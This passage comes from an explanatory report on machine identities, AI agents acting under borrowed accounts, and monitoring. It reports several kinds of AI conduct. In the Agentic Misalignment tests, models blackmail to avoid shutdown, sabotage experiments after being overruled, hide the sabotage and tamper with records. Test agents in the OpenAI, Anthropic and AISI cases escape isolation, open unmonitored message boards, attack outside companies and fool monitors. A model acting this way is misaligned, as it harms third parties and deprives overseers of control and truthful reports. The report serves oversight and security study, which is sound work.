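| Sophos | Sells security products | Credentials that let software reach resources without a person | 11% continually replace or audit them |
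| SANS | Trains security staff | Service accounts, keys, bots and workload identities | 76% of organisations report growth |

The number of identities a survey reports depends heavily on how it defines an identity. The retailer's backup job has one service account, a secret key, and possibly a certificate that proves which machine it runs on. It would count as one identity in a survey of accounts, but might count as two or three in a survey of credentials.

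AI agents account for 79 of the 109 machine identities per human in the Palo Alto Networks figures. That number is hard to believe. ITPro reports a Microsoft prediction of 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028, but at 79 agents per employee, organisations with a combined staff of about 16 million would already have that many. The survey's forecasts also look doubtful. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77% in a year and human identities by 56%, but few workforces grow nearly that fast.

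The choice of definition affects how much monitoring an organisation thinks it can handle. Suppose that in a company with 1,000 employees, each machine identity causes one false alarm a year, and each alarm takes five minutes to check. At 109 identities per employee, the company gets about 300 false alarms a day, enough to occupy three analysts full time. At 30 per employee, it gets about 80, which one analyst can check. The number of alarms could be lower still, since a certificate and a key belonging to one program may not produce separate alarms.

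The surveys agree more on how machine identities are managed, which seems to be mostly manually and infrequently. In ManageEngine's survey, only 12% of organisations had fully automated creating, changing and removing them. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) found that about 30% check in real time how machine identities and AI are used, while many more are very confident that they can find all such identities. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) concluded that most organisations manage AI identities with older tools and manual processes.

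Security Management reports Sophos's finding that 34% of organisations regularly replace or audit the credentials of service accounts and other machine identities, but it also reports that 38% do so quarterly and 11% continually. These figures are consistent only if "regularly" excludes some of the quarterly checks. Sophos also found that 24% of organisations monitor continually for unusual logins of any kind and 28% check once a quarter. The intruder was active in Cloudflare's Salesforce account for six days, so a quarterly check would have found the logins about six weeks late on average.

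Sophos also asked organisations what had caused their identity-related breaches. About 41% blamed weak management of machine identities, and 39% blamed weak management of employees' identities. If machine identities really outnumber human ones by 100 to one and contribute to about as many breaches, the average machine identity is far less dangerous than the average employee's account. An organisation could then reasonably monitor most machine identities lightly and concentrate on the few that can reach something valuable, but it would first have to know which those are. *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* (Jackson, 2026) reported that only 30% of organisations in a 2025 survey by BeyondID, an identity-security firm, regularly mapped their machine identities to critical assets.

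## AI agents acting under a trusted identity

Before an AI agent can work on a company's systems, the company has to decide which account the agent will use. The company can lend it an employee's login, let it share a service account with other programs, or create a separate identity for it. This choice affects who is blamed when something goes wrong and which monitoring exemptions the agent receives along with its access.

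### One task under three identities

Suppose Dana, who works in customer service at the retailer, asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records overnight. Between one and two in the morning, it merges 4,000 pairs. A few hundred of the pairs turn out to belong to different people with the same name, and an investigator opens the database's log to find out what happened.

| Identity the agent used | What the log records | Whom the log points to | Monitoring the agent inherits |
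|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | 4,000 merges by Dana | Dana | An ordinary employee's, less any exemption Dana has |
| Shared maintenance account | 4,000 merges by the maintenance account | Whoever looks after the older programs | Light, possibly with no alert for bulk changes |
| Its own identity, with authority delegated by Dana | 4,000 merges by the agent on Dana's behalf | The agent, and Dana as the person who authorised it | Whatever the company sets up for it |

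With Dana's login, the agent can do everything else Dana can, such as issue refunds. NIST says this arrangement undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't later deny it. Dana may be blamed for the agent's mistake, or she could merge the records herself and blame the agent. One advantage is that a detector tuned to human behaviour has a good chance of noticing the agent, because no clerk merges more than one record a second for an hour. That advantage disappears if the login belongs to a senior administrator whose alerts analysts usually close.

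The shared maintenance account is probably the worst choice for monitoring. It changes thousands of records every night, so the security team may have switched off the alert for bulk changes years before the agent arrived. That exemption would have been meant for a script that ran the same commands each time, but it would now also cover an agent that chooses its own. Nothing in the log leads the investigator to Dana.

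When the agent has its own identity, it connects as itself and shows that Dana has allowed it only to merge customer records, and only until six in the morning. The log still can't show whether Dana asked it to merge everyone with the same name or whether it misread a more careful request. To find out, the company must also keep her instructions. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions asked for this kind of distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did.

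An agent with its own identity doesn't inherit anyone's monitoring exemptions. However, a behaviour-based detector has no history for a new agent, and an administrator tired of the agent's alerts can exempt it like any other account.

### The confused deputy

Shared authority caused trouble long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write in the folder.

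Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. The obvious repairs didn't work well. If the compiler refused to write debugging information anywhere in the protected folder, it would block users who had a legitimate reason to put files there. If it refused only the billing file, someone would have to update it for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

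The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but according to Hardy, it became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. An organisation can make the same mistake by letting an AI agent use an old service account whose permissions and exemptions may have been reasonable for the programs that used it before.

Suppose Dana isn't allowed to see customers' payment details, but the maintenance account is. If she asks an agent running under that account for a full export of customer histories, she may receive the payment details too, and the log will show only routine work by the maintenance account. A stranger with no account might get the same result by hiding instructions in a customer message that the agent reads. A monitoring exemption for the agent therefore also covers everyone who can influence it.

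Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. A user with no capability for the billing file could not give one to the compiler, so the compiler could not overwrite that file by mistake.

Delegated authority can protect Dana's employer in a similar way if the agent has only the permissions she delegated. The protection is weaker if the agent also has broad permissions of its own. A compiler's code fixes which capability it uses for each purpose, but an AI agent decides this as it works, so a misleading instruction could lead it to use the wrong one.

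### NIST's work on agent identity

Booth and colleagues proposed a NIST project that would link each agent to a specific user and each action to the agent that took it. The project would also track the prompts and data behind an agent's actions, which would help with cases like Dana's export. Their draft leaves some of the hardest questions open, including how an agent can record its intentions in a form nobody can alter. It does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, because a company has less control over them and can see less of what they do.

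*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. NIST's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now refers to AI as "SI", for Super Intelligence. The agency has published a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback as it releases material, but it has not yet published the practical guide it planned. Respondents to a separate consultation on agent security widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026).

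Companies don't have to wait for the guide, because NIST says existing standards already cover many business uses. With one of them, OAuth 2.0, Dana can approve a request from the agent without giving it her password. The agent receives a token that sets out what it may do, and presents the token to the database. A newer addition to the standard helps protect against token theft by making the agent prove it also holds a secret key. Another proposal would reduce the authority passed on each time one agent hands work to another.

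Consumer services have a harder problem, because they don't control the agents their customers use. If a customer gives an agent their password, the service may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026. These identities might make the secure method easier for AWS customers.

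### The Kiro outage

AWS's AI coding agent, Kiro, also acted under a borrowed identity in mid-December 2025, according to press reports, when engineers let it change a customer-facing system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the system was interrupted for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

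Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only the service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false.

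The accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment and the newspaper's sources don't deny that the engineer's permissions were too broad. The permissions made the deletion possible, and Kiro apparently chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same, but an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a system that customers were using.

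If the report about approvals is accurate, AWS had a sensible approval rule for Kiro, but the rule didn't apply when Kiro worked through someone who was exempt from it. Neither side has described how AWS monitored Kiro, so there may have been no monitoring exemption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which should help whether a bad decision comes from an engineer or an agent.

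*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a more cautious arrangement for an agent used by a team that works on Kiro. The agent investigates alarms about live systems and recommends what to do, and the engineer on call decides. About 97% of the agent's actions only read data, and the team can put checks on the rest. The source is a blog that promotes Kiro, but the design is sound because an agent that mostly reads data can't delete much, although it could still leak what it reads.

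### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

Kiro's reported decision looks like poor judgement, since nobody has suggested that it knew its operators would object. Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments tested whether agents would knowingly act against their operators. The researchers gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's information and put them in a dilemma. In the best-known scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and a chance to let someone die.

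Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a later account of the company's attempts to fix the problem. Anthropic now thinks the main cause was its training, which had taught Claude to behave well mostly through ordinary conversations without tools and did not carry over well to work as an agent. Training one model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%.

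Critics of the experiments object that the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic has partly conceded the point. The company says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5's system card, the report published with the model, says the model often remarked that it was being tested. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results for this reason and said it did not trust the scenarios to represent behaviour in real situations. A perfect score is weak evidence of good character if the model knows it is being tested. The earlier 96% may also be a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail a real engineer.

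The results also depended heavily on wording. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested an instruction similar to an employer telling staff what a job requires. In a scenario about an extramarital affair, telling GPT-4.1 to act as a "principal" reduced blackmail from 65% to 11%. That is a large improvement for one line of instructions, but with blackmail still at 11%, a company couldn't rely on it as its only safeguard.

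*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in scenarios that look more like office work. In one, the agent was helping a fictional AI laboratory with an experiment after its manager had overruled its objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run it sabotaged the experiment, reported a routine success, and admitted the truth only when the manager asked specific questions about what had run. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of them interfered openly, by pausing the work and telling the team.

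In another scenario, an agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records for him in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's investors after he had told it to stop taking actions. The researchers consider both the tampering and the warning wrong and think the agent should have refused to continue. Because the agent was using the founder's laptop, an investigator might have attributed both to him.

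The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them using some of the models they tested, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't obviously explain the sabotage, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The experiments show that some agents can recognise their operator's wishes, act against them and hide it.

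### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Evidence from real work is harder to get, because most of it belongs to AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share some for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored the models.

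METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. An active investigation would have found a large rogue deployment, and a determined company could have shut it down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

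METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some of the evidence on motive. It lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from published documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail scenario. It scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

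METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people, either to complete the task or to appear to have completed it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. So an employer should probably worry more about what an agent will do to finish its current task than about long-term plans. An agent focused on its current task can still do serious damage, especially if a trusted account lets it take a shortcut that nobody will notice.

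None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. This is a good reason not to exempt agents from it, but the catalogue, like the record of human insiders, includes only what someone discovered.

The count of 44 is also a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and picked the ones it thought most interesting. Anthropic's published reports supplied 21 of the incidents, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors. More serious incidents may have gone unreported.

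METR acknowledges other limits of its report. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and the companies could remove confidential details. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing detail was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also needed to stay on good terms with the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses, though METR thought models of the time would have had great difficulty exploiting them. The report and the test both predate the summer's incidents, in which models broke into real companies' systems.

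### How far an agent resembles an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from an AI model with access to sensitive government systems is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by a human insider. Both have legitimate access and can do harm with it, on purpose or by accident. Most US insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes built on them may not cover AI models. The paper is right that this gap needs closing, but a programme designed for people would fit agents badly in several ways.

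To find a motive, investigators look for debts, grievances and foreign contacts, because these have led people to betray their employers, but an AI agent has no debts. If METR is right, the best warning sign for an agent is a hard task with a strong incentive to appear successful, which an employer can identify before the work begins. Some agents may also have acquired unwanted goals in training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compares them to employees who sincerely believe in a slightly wrong version of the organisation's aims.

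The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, because by definition it behaves well when tested. That is true of any agent that fits the definition, but it doesn't show how many do. Testing did reveal Claude Opus 4's readiness to blackmail. In some ways agents are easier to vet than people, since a company can put the same agent through a thousand difficult situations and repeat the tests whenever its model, tools or permissions change. Pistillo and colleagues sensibly recommend testing an agent in the setting where it will work and continuing to check its reliability.

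Deterrence applies less well to AI agents than to human insiders. Hanssen said a high risk of detection would have stopped him, but in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario the risk seems to have changed only Gemini's method. Gemini reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team, who would probably restart it, and decided to interfere subtly instead. This is one transcript from a fictional setting, but it suggests that a monitor may encourage an agent to hide its resistance if the agent expects only open resistance to be noticed. A safeguard that blocks the harmful action doesn't depend on how the agent weighs the risk of detection.

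Blocking also matters more because agents act quickly. Williams stole from Trenchant for more than three years, but Dana's agent merged 4,000 records in an hour. An analyst who reviews the log each morning would be too late to prevent the harm, even if they caught every problem.

The analogy is weakest when many copies of one model work at once. Separation of duties works because if one clerk is dishonest, a second clerk probably isn't. Suppose each of two approvers has a 1% chance of approving a harmful request. If they fail independently, both will approve it one time in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model and fail on the same requests, both will approve it one time in 100, the same as with a single approver.

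The problem may extend to models that monitor other models. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an operator's instructions in transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds. The correct answer was always no. When Claude Opus 4.8 learned that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, it answered incorrectly 74% of the time. When it learned that the incorrect answer would do so instead, it answered incorrectly 3% of the time. In the first condition, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 1% of the time.

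The researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other developers' models might do as badly on other subjects. Stricter instructions reduced the errors considerably. Still, the result is a reason to have a person or a different developer's model check at least some of an agent's work. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to help score its incidents, seven of which came from that model's system card. METR's staff set the broad severity levels, and no training depended on the scores, so this probably had little effect.

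Identical copies also make sampling more useful. If one clerk in 100 is dishonest, a reviewer who reads everything five clerks do has a 5% chance of including the dishonest one. But suppose 100 copies of an agent share a fault, and each has a 10% chance of showing it in a given week. A reviewer who reads everything five copies do, and would recognise the fault, has a 41% chance of finding it within a week and an 88% chance within four weeks. The company can then correct all 100 copies. The sample has to include copies that work under trusted accounts, because a fault may appear only when an agent has broad access.

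Finally, an agent often writes down its reasoning as it works. The FBI could have read Hanssen's searches, but it had no record of his thinking. METR found that the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so reading it was likely to expose misconduct. Gemini's plan to interfere subtly, for example, appeared in its written reasoning. But written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and later models may be able to do more without it, so METR's finding needs rechecking with each generation. The reasoning is also useful only if the company keeps it and someone reads it. If a monitoring exemption covers the reasoning, investigators have only the agent's actions, as with a human insider. If the agent used a borrowed login, those actions will appear under someone else's name.

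## Test environments and red teams

To find out how much harm an agent can do, an organisation has to let it try, so test environments often have the fewest safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real companies or people during tests of the models' hacking ability. All three had deliberately turned off some safeguards, but they had a good reason for only some of the missing safeguards.

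### Why tests run with safeguards off

In ExploitGym, the test behind OpenAI's incident, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must build a working attack that retrieves a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it turns off the classifiers that would normally block such work. This lets it estimate the most a model can do and decide what safeguards the released model needs. AISI's *Incident Report* gives much the same reason for its own tests.

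This reason applies to safeguards that would stop the agent from attacking its practice target. OpenAI's tests also ran without three other safeguards: the standing instructions that tell a customer's agent to stay within bounds, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour.

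After the incident, OpenAI found that agents given the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Instructions to be careful might also make an agent too timid to attack its intended target, so a tester could reasonably leave them out. That reason doesn't apply to leaving out a monitor that only alerts staff.

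### Deconfliction

Human red teams faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. If a company's defenders know about an exercise, they will be unusually alert, and the company learns little about how they perform on an ordinary day. If nobody knows, the defenders may shut down an important system because of a drill. The usual solution is deconfliction, in which a small group knows the dates, targets and limits of the exercise and can establish whether a suspicious action belongs to it.

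Suppose the retailer hires a red team for two weeks and tells only its head of security and a deputy. The red team logs the time and machine for everything it does. On the fourth night, an analyst finds an unfamiliar program on the backup server. The analyst investigates it as a real attack and reports it to the deputy before disconnecting the server. The deputy asks the red team whether it installed that program on that server at that time. If the action is in the team's log, the exercise can go on. If it isn't, the retailer has a real intruder, and checking with the red team has delayed its response by only a few minutes.

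The deputy has to ask about the specific action. If the deputy only tells the analyst that a test is under way, the analyst can take that as a reason not to respond, and a real intruder can work undisturbed. The same can happen when a test of an emergency account is handled carelessly.

The deputy also needs to check that the action was within the agreed limits. A tester who strayed into a supplier's network would have to stop, even though the intrusion came from the exercise. Human testers seldom cause this problem, because they have agreed to the limits, can be reached by phone and could face prosecution for ignoring them. An AI agent may not have received a clear statement of the limits. Tracing an alert to an AI test therefore gives little assurance that the activity is harmless.

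### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI meant the agents involved in its incident to work alone and, in most cases, without internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training began using this service to leave notes for one another, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team noticed an agent using this unsanctioned message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board.

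On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning machines inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

The responders completed the first half of deconfliction by identifying which test the activity came from, but they let it continue although it had gone beyond what the test allowed. OpenAI has not published their reasons, so we can only guess that they were reassured because it was a test. The decision was less careless than it looks in retrospect, since any test of hacking ability will set off alarms, and stopping every such test would make testing impossible. But the exercise did not include a message board shared by agents that were supposed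 to be isolated.

The agents' heavy use of the package service made it crash on 4 July. The next day, investigators found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had taken control of the service as an administrator. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route they had found. They also stopped giving new agents the login that many agents had shared. Sharing it had presumably made it harder to tell from the service's own records which agent had done what. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. On 8 July the agents reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board.

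Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the worker machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face said five customer datasets were affected, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

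OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public the next day.

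California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its tests adequately. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, so the number alone is a poor guide to how often something like the Hugging Face attack nearly happened.

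### Would a monitor have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most important training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not run them on these evaluations, but it did keep transcripts, which investigators later used to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI may simply have started with its coding agents, without ever deciding that tests deserved less scrutiny. Either way, monitors would probably have checked an agent that behaved like this while writing code for an employee, so the tests were in effect exempt from monitoring because of their environment.

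OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to help its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, and then judged the improved system on the same incident. A fairer test would run OpenAI's June monitors, unchanged, on the July transcripts. It would also count false alarms, because staff would soon have ignored a monitor that paged them about every hacking test.

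Even so, the estimate is plausible, because a monitor didn't need to be especially capable to detect this behavior. OpenAI found that the agents often described their attempts to cheat very openly in their reasoning, and they discussed breaking into Hugging Face in plain terms.

However, paging staff earlier might not have stopped the test sooner. They had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause a serious case unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may therefore help as much as the new monitors.

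### Scale and motive

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

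The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored them, and secondarily to steal answers. Many had tasks that appear impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

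The agents seem to have had no larger aim than passing a test, yet that was enough to lead to a serious attack on another company. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents overreach mostly to finish the task in hand or to appear to have finished it. It also means that the warning sign was visible in advance, because OpenAI could have checked its own results for tasks that no model had solved.

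The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. More than 90% of those already active on the message board joined in anyway, partly because they thought it would help the others. Some refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the activity "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Human employees might have told a manager, but these agents recorded their objections in transcripts and on the board, which no monitor was reading.

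Because so many agents took part, even a small random sample would probably have revealed the problem. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, about 4% of them used the board, and a random sample of 100 would have had a 98% chance of including at least one that did. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so OpenAI would have needed another model to read them, and that model would have had to do so while the agents were still running.

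The outside investigation was limited to a period OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove confidential details. The company's safeguards and its response were out of scope, so the researchers could confirm what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. METR found that this model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the researchers. The researchers also had to treat any records the agents could write to as weak evidence of what the agents did.

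### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

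Claude had to find a flag by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. Anthropic's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. The test machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another company. The Claude models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its released models.

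In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real. None of the organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

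The first search missed some transcripts. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

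Anthropic deserves credit for searching before anyone complained, which was possible only because it had kept the transcripts. Still, it took Anthropic about seven months to find the January incident. The wider search is reassuring about harm done over the internet but less so about other harm, because transcripts without signs of internet access never reached the second stage. The reviewer was also a Claude model judging other Claude models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

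In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target did not prove that they had left the simulation. Since September, the company has instead attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

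Anthropic got some of the new evidence by rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts after editing what they saw. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is hard to explain if it attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. The other models look somewhat better. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had originally stopped on its own, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

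Anthropic also checked whether its newer safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

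An AI monitor accepted a suspected model's claim that its activity was only part of the test, which is the mistake that deconfliction is meant to prevent. A monitor could avoid this error by checking the model's claims against something the model does not control, such as the test's written limits or a separate record of network traffic.

### The AI Security Institute's case

In late July, AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models from different developers. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, or on outside services.

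Seventeen of these actions came from Mythos 5, in nine of the 43 runs it took part in (about one in five), and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a volunteer maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

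These agents had clearer instructions than Anthropic's did. OpenAI (2026) says that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems that were off limits. The prompt did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

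AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

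This is close to how deconfliction should work. The alert quickly reached people who knew what the test permitted, and they checked the agent's actions against those limits even after learning that the traffic came from a test. AISI had an easier decision than OpenAI's responders because it was running far fewer agents and had found an attack on an outside project. However, its response came three days after the unsanctioned activity began.

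### Rival explanations

The organisations have variously blamed weak isolation, misaligned models, missing monitoring and slow escalation. These explanations are compatible, but their importance differs from case to case.

| Case | Internet access | How the tester found out | Delay after the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Restricted, but agents got around the restrictions | Security alert inside OpenAI | Eight days |
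| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | Search of old transcripts | Up to about seven months |
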